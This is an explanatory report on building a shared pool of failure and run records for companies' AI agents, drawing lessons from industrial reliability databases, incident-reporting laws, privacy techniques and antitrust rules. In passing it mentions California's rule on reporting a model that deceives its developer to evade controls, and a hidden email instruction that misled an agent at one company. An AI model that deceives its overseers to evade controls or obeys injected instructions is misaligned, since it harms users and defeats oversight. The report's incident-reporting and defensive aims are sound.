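*Offshore & Onshore Reliability Data (OREDA) Collection* (Clavé, 2017) describes how these rules affected the oil company Total. In 2014 Total owed data for the coming three-year phase. It also owed Statoil, another member, for data Statoil had supplied on its behalf in the previous phase. If Total failed to meet either obligation, it would have to leave and lose access to the data from both phases. Its managers decided to stay because OREDA was their main source for safety studies and let them compare their equipment with other companies'. They budgeted 72 working days for the first year and filled in about 170 spreadsheets.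 The data covered 12 years of Total's commitments, twice the target.

Total collected this data from the subsidiaries that were best at maintenance, monitoring and reporting. That was practical, but equipment at well-run sites may fail less often than elsewhere. The pool could similarly underestimate failures if a travel company sent records only from its best-organized office. The pool operator should choose at random which offices or months the records come from.

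OREDA has also had trouble keeping its data current. It had 10 or 11 members in the late 1990s. Kråkenes, Lee and colleagues (2025) count six in *Towards a reliability database for hydrogen equipment* and say that these struggle to supply enough recent data. Mergers between oil companies may explain some of the decline in membership. Selvik and Isaksen (2016) expected cost cutting to reduce the quality of the industry's data, and wanted maintenance staff to see more clearly how collecting data helps them.

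Germany's nuclear database, ZEDB, gave its contributors more help. It covered 18,219 components at 21 plants, including one each in the Netherlands and Switzerland. Becker and colleagues report that its operator trained plant staff every year and collected the data itself for several utilities. Software rejected inconsistent records, and specialists sent questionable ones back to the plant. The plants got failure rates for more than three quarters of the mechanical and electrical components in their safety analyses. But the database stopped adding operating experience after 2013, by which time Germany had shut about 40% of its nuclear plants. Old failure rates for valves can stay useful for years, but an agent pool that stopped collecting data would soon describe versions that nobody used.

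American nuclear companies contributed reliability data partly to avoid regulation. In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was considering a compulsory database because many plants contributed little to the voluntary one. It put the plan aside when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body founded after the Three Mile Island accident, took over the voluntary database. The Commission proposed a reporting rule again in 1996 and dropped it when the industry offered data from INPO's next system, EPIX. The Commission has since used these records to publish average failure rates, although some plants estimated rather than counted how often their equipment had started.

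The US military and its contractors share information through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP). It began in 1959 so that missile contractors wouldn't all repeat the same tests on the same parts. Members can see test results and warnings about defective or counterfeit parts for free. Since December 2019, federal rules have required many contractors to report suspected counterfeits and serious defects in widely used parts within 60 days. Buyers can learn from the warnings which parts to check, but usually not how many of those parts worked.

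NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System was created after a TWA flight crashed in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but according to the pilots' magazine *Aviation Safety*, there was no good way to tell the rest of the industry. *Secret is safe*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, adds that United had reported the incident, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

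The FAA started a reporting programme the following April, then decided within months that NASA should receive the reports. Under the current rules in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes the names of everyone involved and returns the identifying slip to the reporter as a receipt. The FAA doesn't ask for the reporter's identity or use the report for enforcement, except in cases of crimes and accidents. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can also avoid a fine or suspension, unless the FAA has found the pilot in violation within the previous five years. The FAA can still record the new violation if it learns of it from another source.

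NASA's aviation safety reporting scheme received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and issued 130 safety alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) says the number of reports rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year. This shows that people were willing to report, but the reports don't count uneventful flights.

| Exchange | Who pays | Who can use it | Main reason to contribute | Main weakness |
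| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OREDA | Members and subscribers | Members in full, subscribers in part | Keeping access | Few members, some old data |
| ZEDB | Plant operators | Plants, with average rates published | Safety analyses | No new data after 2013 |
| INPO's databases | Nuclear companies | INPO's members and the regulator | Avoiding a compulsory system | Uneven early reporting |
| GIDEP | US government | Approved US and Canadian bodies and companies | Fewer repeated tests, contract rules | Warnings without failure rates |
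| NASA's system | FAA | Anyone, after NASA removes names | Protection from penalties | Reporters choose what to send |

### Who should run a pool for agents

A developer that hosts the agent can collect data on exposure most easily, though often not data on outcomes. But a high failure rate would hurt its sales, so it might blame failures on customers' instructions or define failure too narrowly. OREDA gives equipment suppliers a more limited role. According to OREDA, suppliers can be associate members and help improve their products, but its directors all work for the energy companies that use the equipment.

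An industry body's members understand the work, but large members may choose definitions that suit them, and the body may hesitate to expel a company that pays much of its budget. If a group of AI developers such as the Frontier Model Forum ran the pool, its members would be judging their own products. Companies that deploy agents have a stronger interest in accurate failure rates because they have to deal with the failures.

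Insurers have long measured failures against exposure. In most US states, they send records of workplace injury claims and payrolls to a rating bureau called NCCI. NCCI estimates the usual losses per $100 of payroll for each type of work, then adjusts each employer's premium based on that employer's record, giving more weight to the records of larger employers, as in partial pooling. Insurers also audit payrolls, because premiums depend on them. An insurer could similarly set premiums for agents per thousand runs and audit the run counts.

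But an insurer sees only the failures that lead to claims. If D's policy covers losses above $10,000, its insurer won't hear about a $60 booking error. The insurer also has a conflict of interest, since it could use a member's records to raise its premium or refuse to cover it. AI cover is also still unsettled. Since January 2026, the standard wording for US business liability policies has included optional exclusions for generative AI.

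A regulator can compel companies to contribute and has no agent of its own to sell, but it may punish the companies it wants to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviewed nine industries and concluded that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages reports. Many countries also lack a body ready to run the pool. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

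A university or other neutral organization can't fine anyone and doesn't sell agents. But it needs funding, which may come from developers. Academic researchers get more credit for a new finding than for processing the same records every month, and a pool may close when its grant ends. A non-profit with long-term contracts might be steadier. One such organization, MITRE, already runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks on AI systems, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

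The best choice to run the pool is probably a non-profit company that deployers own and that hires an outside analyst. OREDA works roughly like this, with an outside firm checking the data and managing the database. An international nuclear exchange described in ICDE's *Project introduction* also uses an outside operating agent. Developers could supply run totals to the pool, while regulators and insurers would see only its published results. The members would still pay the analyst, so the contract should let the analyst publish methods and failure rates without the members' approval.

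### Giving companies a reason to contribute

The simplest incentive is to show the results only to contributors. In the example with 100 travel companies, a company that withholds its records gains nothing, while one that contributes gains $3,000 after costs. This works only once the pool is large enough. With 40 members, each receives a benefit of 40 × $50 = $2,000, which just covers its costs. With ten members, each loses $1,500 a year. A sponsor could cover the first ten members' losses for $15,000 a year, which would be a small sum for a large developer or a government.

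D has no runs to contribute before it starts using the agent. The pool could let D pay a fee, or give it immediate access in return for a promise to contribute data later. Total similarly owed data for a phase in which Statoil had contributed on its behalf. Sharing results only with contributors can also raise antitrust problems if the results give them an advantage over competitors.

Companies may still stay out if they think a report could be used against them in court. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) quotes both sides. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that reporting could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said that a well-designed system would reduce the risk, because companies could show that they had learned from incidents and acted responsibly.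 Both could be right, because a report is evidence of care if the company then fixes the fault, and of negligence if the company ignores it.

A law could stop courts from using a company's report to the pool as evidence, while leaving injured customers free to use the company's ordinary business records. That would resemble NASA's system, which protects the report but doesn't erase the violation. Contractors that report counterfeit electronic parts to GIDEP are similarly protected from being sued over the report, but members of the proposed SAFE exchange would not be.

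An insurer could pay for contributions through lower premiums. If D's liability cover costs $20,000 a year, a 10% discount would repay the $2,000 it spends on contributing. The insurer would benefit if the records helped it price policies more accurately or helped D avoid losses. The nuclear power industry's mutual insurer already takes INPO's evaluations of plants into account when it sets premiums. The discount should depend on complete reporting, because a discount for low failure rates would give members a reason to hide failures.

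Large customers can also make contributing a condition of a contract, as the US government does with GIDEP. An airline could require the travel companies that sell its tickets to contribute their agents' records. The travel companies could require the developer to send monthly run totals to the pool. Small deployers may have too little bargaining power to demand this on their own, so the pool could write a standard clause for them.

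Compulsory reporting would end free riding, at least for the failures it covers. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that injuries at US mines fell after companies had to include their mines' safety records in financial filings. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI risks to existing filings and point to the rule that listed companies must disclose material cyberattacks within four days. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes that companies report AI incidents to an independent outside body. Thierer prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents, because broad requirements can be burdensome without producing useful information. Monthly failure and run counts would take less work to supply than detailed reports, but a law requiring them from every small shop would be hard to justify for wrong refunds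 alone.

### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require incident reports, mostly from developers.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | The market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days after learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
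| AI Act, high-risk systems | The deployer | Serious incidents | The provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |

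Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many that companies use in hiring, credit scoring and education. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for most of them from August 2026 to December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives them between 2 and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm.

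California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report catastrophic harm, deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to keep thresholds like these adjustable as AI changes.

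Neither law would cover an ordinary wrong refund. Even for incidents that qualify, neither law requires companies to report the total number of runs, and reports under the AI Act go to authorities, so other deployers may never see them. Companies would therefore need a separate reason to contribute to a pool, though they could reuse the logs they keep for legal reports.

### Catching false and selective reports

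Once access or a discount depends on contributing, some members may send poor data. A company could leave out embarrassing failures, report only its easiest work, or invent successful runs to reach the minimum volume. It might also exaggerate its failures to discourage competitors from using the same agent.

Suppose D has 1,000 runs with 20 failures but reports only five of them. An auditor who rechecks a random 100 of the 995 reported successes has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 15 hidden failures. One missed failure doesn't prove dishonesty, since D's staff might have overlooked it, so the auditor should look for signs that the staff knew about the failure, such as an apology to the customer or a corrected booking.

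Audits would deter D if its expected loss from getting caught were greater than what it saves by cheating. Suppose hiding failures saves D $2,000 a year and the pool expels cheats for five years. If expelled, D would lose $3,000 a year in benefits, or $15,000 in total, so cheating stops paying when the yearly chance of getting caught is above $2,000/$15,000, or about 13%. Each audit has about an 80% chance of finding a hidden failure, so the pool would need to audit about one member in six each year. At $5 per recheck, 17 audits of 100 runs each would cost $8,500, or $85 for each of the 100 members.

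The penalty should be for hiding failures, not for having them. Otherwise a member with a poor record would have even more reason to conceal it. The auditor should also choose the runs after D has submitted its counts, so D can't prepare a clean sample.

Reports from other people can expose omissions without a full audit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study that estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. One system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff provided 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%.

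An agent pool could estimate how many failures a deployer had by comparing the deployer's list with complaints that customers send to the developer. Suppose the deployer reports 40 failures and the developer confirms 30 from complaints, with 20 appearing on both lists. The deployer then reported 20 of the 30 failures confirmed from complaints, or two thirds. If it reported the same share of all its failures, there were about 40/(2/3) = 60. The true number is probably higher, because the deployer is more likely to notice a failure when a customer complains.

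The developer's run totals provide another check. If D reports 8,000 runs but the developer billed it for 10,000, D has to explain the other 2,000. If D reports 12,000, it may have invented some or counted them twice. Even if the totals match, D could have recorded failures as successes. The developer might also tolerate invented successes that make its agent look better. The auditor should therefore trace a random sample of runs to the bookings or payments they produced.

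## Protecting personal data and trade secrets

An auditor has to open D's logs to trace a run to the booking it produced. The logs contain customers' names, flights and payment details, as well as the agent's instructions, which could show a competitor when D gives refunds and how much it will spend to keep a customer. An airline that could identify D's failures in the pool might not renew D's contract. The pool therefore has to protect customers' personal data, business methods and the identity of companies with poor records, and different legal duties apply to each.

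### Privacy law, trade secrets and contracts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a customer or an employee. A company needs a legal basis to use such data, must inform those people of who will receive it, and may not collect more than its purpose requires. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data.

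Deleting names from logs often doesn't make the logs anonymous. A message about missing a funeral in Porto could identify a customer to anyone who knows the family. The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically find out.

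The draft follows a case about the failed bank Banco Popular. An EU agency asked the bank's former shareholders for comments, then gave some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte with codes instead of names. The Court of Justice held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that coded data isn't necessarily personal for a recipient that can't identify anyone. But the agency could identify the shareholders, so it had to inform them when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them too. D would likewise have to tell its customers before sending coded logs to a pool. If the pool operator analysed those logs on D's behalf, the EDPB would treat them as personal data for the operator too, even if the operator couldn't identify any customers.

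Trade secret law protects business methods. In the EU, information qualifies if it isn't generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. D can show its refund rules to the operator under a confidentiality agreement without losing this protection, but would lose it if the operator published them. D should also check whether it has promised secrecy to its airlines or to the agent's developer.

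A company with a poor record must rely mainly on its contract with the pool for protection, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. However, figures about a company can be personal data if someone uses them to judge an individual. The EDPB gives the example of a car's service record that reveals how productive a mechanic is. If one employee approves all of D's bookings, the share of errors missed in D's review is also a record of that employee's work.

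These rules could still change. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft guidelines ran until October 30, 2026. The European Commission has proposed a narrower definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed in October to keep the existing definition, while the European Parliament had yet to settle its position. Rudl (2026) notes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states also want to protect trade secrets.

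### Sharing counts instead of logs

The beta-binomial model needs only two numbers from each company for each category: the number of failures and the number of runs. B can send "12 failures in 200 runs" without sharing the 200 conversations. Nobody could normally identify a customer from those numbers. B must still use its logs lawfully when it counts the runs and failures.

Competitors could roughly estimate C's size even from a count, such as its 4,870 booking changes a month. C could round its run total to 5,000, which would change its failure rate only from 0.103% to 0.100%. It shouldn't round its five failures to ten, because that would double the rate.

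The pool loses a lot of information when it collects only counts. The operator can't look for the causes of B's failures, or check whether B's staff count a late change as a failure while C's staff don't. If members later suspect that vouchers confuse the agent, the operator can't separate the earlier failures into those with and without vouchers.

The operator can check whether members grade by the same standards without using customers' data. It could write 50 fictional booking changes and ask every member's reviewers to grade them. If B's reviewers fail 12 and C's fail six, the two companies are using different standards. Finding causes or testing new explanatory variables requires searching the real logs, but each company can search its own.

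### How Sentinel sends questions to the data

The FDA's Sentinel system, which the agency used to compare bleeding in patients on dabigatran with bleeding in patients on warfarin, leaves medical records with the insurers and health systems that hold them. The table shows the procedure described in FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* and Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), and adds an equivalent for the travel companies.

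| Step | In Sentinel | In a pool of travel companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common format | Each data holder converts its own records | Each company converts its agent's logs |
| Quality check | Software checks more than 900 parameters, and the data holder reviews the errors | Software looks for missing run numbers and impossible dates |
| Query | An operations center writes one program for everyone | The operator writes a program that counts failures with and without vouchers |
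| Local analysis | Each data holder runs the program behind its own firewall | Each company runs the program on its own logs |
| Results | Data holders return results that don't identify patients, and the center combines them | Companies return four numbers each |

The FDA has no direct access to the patient records. By October 2025, Sentinel Initiative counted 405 million patients with both medical and drug coverage, some probably more than once because they had changed insurers. Together they had 1.5 billion years of coverage, and the records of 138.7 million members were still growing.

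In 2023 the FDA received reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Individual trials had too few cases to show whether the drugs raised the risk, so the FDA combined 91 trials. It also used Sentinel to compare people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with those who had started another type of diabetes drug. The comparison covered 2,243,138 people and used data from ten data holders. Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports 1.13 cases of self-harm per 1,000 patient-years with GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 with the others. After adjustment, the risk with GLP-1 drugs was 0.93 times the risk with the others, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.08, so an increase of more than 8% was unlikely. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts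 from three weight-loss drugs (FDA, 2026).

Sentinel has also helped the FDA decide to remove a safety check, and D faces a similar decision about its reviewer. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, and from 2015 a programme required doctors to document regular blood tests. The FDA used Sentinel to study how many patients took the drug, whether they had the tests and how often their blood counts fell. After seeing this and other evidence, the agency's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the documentation was unnecessary for safe use, and the programme ended in June 2025.

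Sentinel's failures show how much detail matters. From 2022 to 2024, its main system was unsuitable for 60 safety concerns because it lacked structured clinical data, such as laboratory results. For 25, the FDA needed information from doctors' notes or other free text. Having too few patients was a reason for only three. These figures exclude most questions about pregnancy, and a concern could be counted under several reasons.

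The FDA has responded with a smaller network that links insurance claims to health records. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* reports that it covers about 25 million people. Sentinel's partners have also begun using software to turn doctors' notes into searchable fields, such as whether a patient smokes. Travel companies would need something similar, because most of an agent's log is free text. Each company could have an AI model record whether each booking involved a voucher, then have staff check a sample. The company should do this before deleting the logs, because the GDPR limits how long it may keep them.

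### When a small category identifies a company

A pool that publishes only totals can still expose its members. In an EDPB example, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report shows that five of its six engineers, who form one team, earn €480,000 of that. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

A pool could make the same mistake by revising old figures. Suppose it reports 41 failures at ten companies in October. Company D then leaves, and the pool republishes the October total without D's data as 29. Anyone who has both totals can work out that D had 12 failures. In a category with only two members, each can also find the other's count by subtracting its own from the total.

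A single figure about a group can sometimes reveal information about every member. The EDPB describes a manager who learns that the whole team answered a survey and that nobody rated the company's culture above 3 out of 5, so the manager knows that everyone on the team is critical of it. Similarly, if the pool reports that all four companies selling cruises have failure rates above 5%, a cruise line can avoid all four.

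Detailed records make companies easier to recognize even without names. Suppose 100 companies use five versions of the agent for five types of task, with four levels of permission and three kinds of human review. That gives 300 possible combinations. If the companies were spread across them at random, about 72% would have a combination that no other company had. A competitor that knew how D used its agent could then find D's record.

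The operator can use the detailed fields in its model but publish only broad categories, each covering a minimum number of companies. Antitrust law may also require a minimum. If the operator leaves out a small category, it also has to make sure nobody can recover that category's figures by subtracting the others from the total.

Serious failures are the hardest to anonymize. If the pool reports one mass cancellation in November and a newspaper has already described one at D, readers will connect the two. EDPB lists investigative journalists among those who might identify people in supposedly anonymous data, and expects AI agents to make such work cheaper. The pool's contract can forbid members to identify each other, but EDPB warns against treating this as equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties may change or ignore the contract.

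### Adding counts that the operator cannot see

Some companies may not want even the operator to see their failures. With secure aggregation, the operator learns the total without learning any company's count. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, which one company adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose A and B choose 730, A and C choose 415, and B and C choose 268.

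| Company | Failures | Random numbers | What it sends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | + 730 + 415 | 1,145 |
| B | 12 | − 730 + 268 | −450 |
| C | 5 | − 415 − 268 | −678 |
| Total | 17 | 0 | 17 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the operator gets the correct total of 17. In practice, companies would choose random numbers from a much larger range so that what each one sends reveals nothing about its count. The method doesn't protect A if B and C share their counts, because they can subtract their combined 17 failures from the total and find that A had none.

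If the operator publishes the pool's curve, B can still get its own estimate by adding its failures and successes to the curve, without showing its record to anyone.

To estimate that curve, the operator needs to know how much the companies differ, which it can't tell from the total. Each company could also send the square of its failure count in the same masked form. Suppose 20 companies with 200 runs each have 80 failures in total, and their squared counts sum to 476. The average is 4 failures, and the variance is 476/20 − 4² = 7.8, which gives a κ of about 200 by the method of moments. If the companies had different numbers of runs, the operator would need a few more sums.

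Similar methods exist for more complicated models. With *BFI (2026)*, a statistical package for medical centers, each center fits a model to its own patients' data and sends only its estimates and a measure of their precision. *Evaluating Organizational Effectiveness in Multi-Site Randomized Trials via Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling (2026)* fits a hierarchical model to the sites' averages and variances and adjusts for differences in local conditions. A pool could use such methods to include explanatory variables without collecting logs.

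Secure aggregation makes cheating harder to catch. The operator can't ask B about its 12 failures or compare B's runs with the developer's billing records. A separate auditor would have to visit the companies and check the counts they sent.

### Differential privacy and rare failures

When the October total fell from 41 to 29, the published totals were enough to expose D, so secure aggregation would not have protected it. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to results before publication. NIST (2025) describes it as a way to quantify the risk to people whose information is in a dataset.

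The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one failure can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.72. A smaller ε gives more privacy. If a competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that a rumoured failure is in the data, a result published at ε = 1 could raise that estimate to 73% at most.

For a count, the operator can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. Its standard deviation is √2 × *m*/ε, where *m* is the most that the protected item can change the total. One failure changes the total by one, so at ε = 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4. To hide all the failures from a company that may contribute up to 20, the noise has to be 20 times as large.

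The table shows the noise for 40 companies at ε = 1, if they have 60 failures in total and if they have 6,000.

| What the noise hides | Who adds it | Standard deviation | Share of 60 failures | Share of 6,000 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One failure | The operator, once | 1.4 | 2% | 0.02% |
| One failure | Each company separately | 8.9 | 15% | 0.15% |
| A whole company | The operator, once | 28 | 47% | 0.5% |
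| A whole company | Each company separately | 179 | 298% | 3% |

Noise of 1.4 hardly matters, because a count of 60 would vary by about 8 from chance alone. With noise of 28, an operator whose true count is 60 would publish a number between 0 and 120 19 times in 20.

Companies that don't trust the operator can avoid most of the extra error that comes from adding noise separately. With secure aggregation, each of the 40 companies can add a share of the noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The shares combine to give total noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the operator never sees an exact count. The protection weakens if many companies tell each other their shares.

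Noise that hides single failures doesn't hide a company's whole record. If the pool had added noise of 1.4 to both October totals, the difference between them would still have been 12, give or take 2. To hide D's whole record, the operator would need the larger noise and a limit on how many failures it counts from each company. With a limit of 20, it would count only 20 of company E's 30 failures, which would make the worst agents look better. Raising the limit to 30 would increase the noise from 28 to 42.

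This makes whole-company privacy impractical for rare failures in a small pool. The other companies in the retailer's example had four wrong refunds in 10,000 runs. Noise of 28 would be 0.28% of those runs, almost three times the failure rate the retailer will accept. To reduce the noise to a tenth of the retailer's limit, the pool would need about 283,000 runs. A pool with only three serious failures could count at most two from each company, but the noise would still be 2.8, almost as large as the count.

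Monthly reports further weaken the protection for companies. A company appears in every report, and 12 reports at ε = 1 add up to ε = 12 over a year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the operator would have to make each month's noise 12 times as large, or about 340 failures. Monthly reports don't add to the risk of exposing an individual failure, because each failure appears in only one month's count.

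Noise distorts the estimate of how much companies differ even more. For the 20 companies whose squared counts added up to 476, if each count is capped at 20 failures, one extra failure could raise that sum by as much as 20² − 19² = 39. Hiding that change at ε = 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 55. Noise of that size would change the estimate of κ from 200 to about 120 or 700, depending on its direction. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models (2026)* found a related problem in simulations that protected whole sites. Very strong privacy could make the standard errors unstable when there were few sites, although moderate noise reduced accuracy only slightly as the number of sites grew.

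*Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (Rijhwani, 2026) tested the whole approach on 6,491 reports of five kinds of complication with devices that remove blood clots. The test treated seven manufacturers and an "other" group as separate sites. Each site sent a count and an exposure for each complication, using secure aggregation and a gamma-Poisson model. Exposure was measured in years of reporting because nobody knew how many procedures had taken place.

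| Method | ε | Prediction score (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate estimates for each site | No privacy noise | 3.19 |
| Complete pooling | No privacy noise | 2.93 |
| Separate estimates with noise | 21.6 | 0.47 |
| Separate estimates with noise | 2.1 | −5.78 |
| Separate estimates with noise | 1.0 | −8.43 |

Even the weakest privacy setting reduced accuracy about ten times as much as ignoring the differences between manufacturers did. That setting also guarantees very little privacy, because at ε = 21.6 one report could change the probability of a result by a factor of more than two billion. Part of the lost accuracy came from releasing noisy results 200 times, which a pool with monthly reports wouldn't need to do. The noise also hid only single reports, not a manufacturer's whole record.

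A new pool should therefore let a trusted operator see each company's exact counts under a strict contract. The operator can publish results for broad categories and add enough noise to hide single failures. It should tell members plainly that these measures don't hide a company's whole record.

### Summarizing failures without sharing conversations

Differential privacy can also help members learn why agents fail. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents a way to summarize chatbot conversations with this protection. The method groups similar conversations, extracts keywords and summarizes each group. Its privacy guarantee doesn't depend on an AI model removing every personal detail, so a missed name or a malicious instruction in a conversation can't break it. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes the method's use in a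 study of Google's image generator, whose researchers couldn't look at individual images or conversations.

Travel companies could use a similar tool on their failed runs and might find, for example, that many involve expired vouchers. Summaries without such a guarantee could include rarer problems but might also leak customers' details. *CLIOPATRA (2026)* is about extracting private information from AI-written summaries.

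A private summary would probably leave out an attack that happened only once, because differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of any single conversation. After an attack like the hidden email instruction at B, the operator should instead send the other members a short warning, once B has approved it. The warning could describe the instruction and the agent's permissions without naming B or the customer.

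## Staying within antitrust law

Because the travel companies compete with one another, antitrust law may bar them from sharing their records even if they hide customers' names and companies' identities. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to exchange information can break this law even if nobody has agreed on a price. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses.

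### When exchanging information is unlawful

US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, but the Supreme Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanges of price information are not among them. Courts judge these exchanges under the rule of reason, which requires a plaintiff to show that the exchange harmed competition. The companies can respond that it also helped competition, for example by lowering costs. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful exchange would have achieved the same benefits.

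Suppose D is considering cutting its booking-change fee from $30 to $25. If its rivals will see the cut within days and match it, D will gain few customers and may keep the fee at $30. The exchange has then weakened competition without any further agreement. If the companies have also agreed to keep fees high, the same information helps them detect any company that charges less.

The US government made this argument against Agri Stats, which collected accounting data from the largest US chicken, pork and turkey processors and sent back detailed reports. In 2009 the head of one chicken company told investors that he had no reason to raise production, because information from Agri Stats showed that "nobody's going to ramp up". The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) contains the complaint, the proposed settlement and the government's explanation of both. The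 government's economist estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% after pork processors stopped participating, and turkey prices by up to 13.6%. Agri Stats argued that there was no empirical evidence of market-wide price increases, and that benchmarking helps companies become more efficient.

The government lists features that make an exchange riskier. The table applies them to a pool of agent records.

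| Feature | Agri Stats | A pool of agent records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | Prices, costs and output | Failure rates and run counts |
| Detailed | Figures for individual plants and very specific products | Exact counts for the operator, averages for members |
| Recent | Weekly reports on the previous week | Monthly reports or faster |
| Reliable | Audited data from company accounts | Audited runs |
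| One-sided | Processors could buy reports, but meat buyers could not | Only contributors see the results |

The pool described so far has the last three features by design. It needs recent records because agents change, audits because members might cheat, and restricted access because companies might not contribute otherwise. Its legal safety therefore depends mostly on keeping sensitive and detailed information from competitors.

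### What an agent's record reveals about a business

A record of how often a purchased tool fails is less sensitive than a price list. The travel companies sell bookings, and the agent is something they buy. D can't work out what its rivals will charge next week from knowing that the agent fails on 2% of booking changes. Sharing this information can also strengthen competition by helping small companies choose better agents and pressing developers to fix faults.

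But sharing failure rates in some forms can harm competition. The law firm WSGR notes that a 2022 settlement with other meat processors defined competitively sensitive information to include quality and innovation as well as prices, costs and output. Customers care whether a travel company handles their bookings correctly, so a failure rate is partly a measure of quality. If B learned that all its rivals' agents were as bad as its own, it would have less reason to improve.

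Competitors can also infer costs from failure rates. B still pays an employee to check each change, while C's agent is reliable enough to work without review, which saves C about $1.90 per change. If C could see B's record, it would know that B's costs were about that much higher and that B would struggle to match a lower fee. C could then cut its fee by less than it would have otherwise.

Run counts are even more sensitive, because they measure output. Suppose D's agent handles 1,000 changes a month, all with human approval, and that number doesn't rise in the busy season. A rival could guess that D's reviewers have no spare time and that D therefore couldn't take on many more customers if the rival raised its prices.

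The pool needs most of this information to calculate failure rates, but members don't need to see each other's.

| Information | What a rival could learn | Safer treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly runs | Sales and spare capacity | The operator publishes totals across companies, after a delay |
| Human review | Labour cost per booking | The operator publishes averages for broad categories |
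| Permissions | Refund limits and other business terms | The operator groups limits into wide bands |
| Failures | Quality, and sometimes cost | Each company sees its own estimate and the pool's curve |
| Price paid for the agent | Costs and bargaining position | The pool doesn't collect it |
| Planned changes | Future prices, capacity or products | The pool doesn't collect them |

Many agent pools would also have members that don't compete with each other. The retailer and a travel company don't need to know each other's costs to set their prices, so they could compare refund errors with much less antitrust risk than two travel companies could. The pool would still have to check that refunds of kettles and refunds of flights are similar enough to combine.

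### Sharing evidence and making decisions together

Suppose the pool reports that agents fail on 6% of group bookings. D can respond by requiring human approval for those bookings. If fifty other companies did the same that week, their similar responses would not by themselves prove an agreement. The legal risk rises sharply if the companies agree with each other not to let agents handle group bookings alone.

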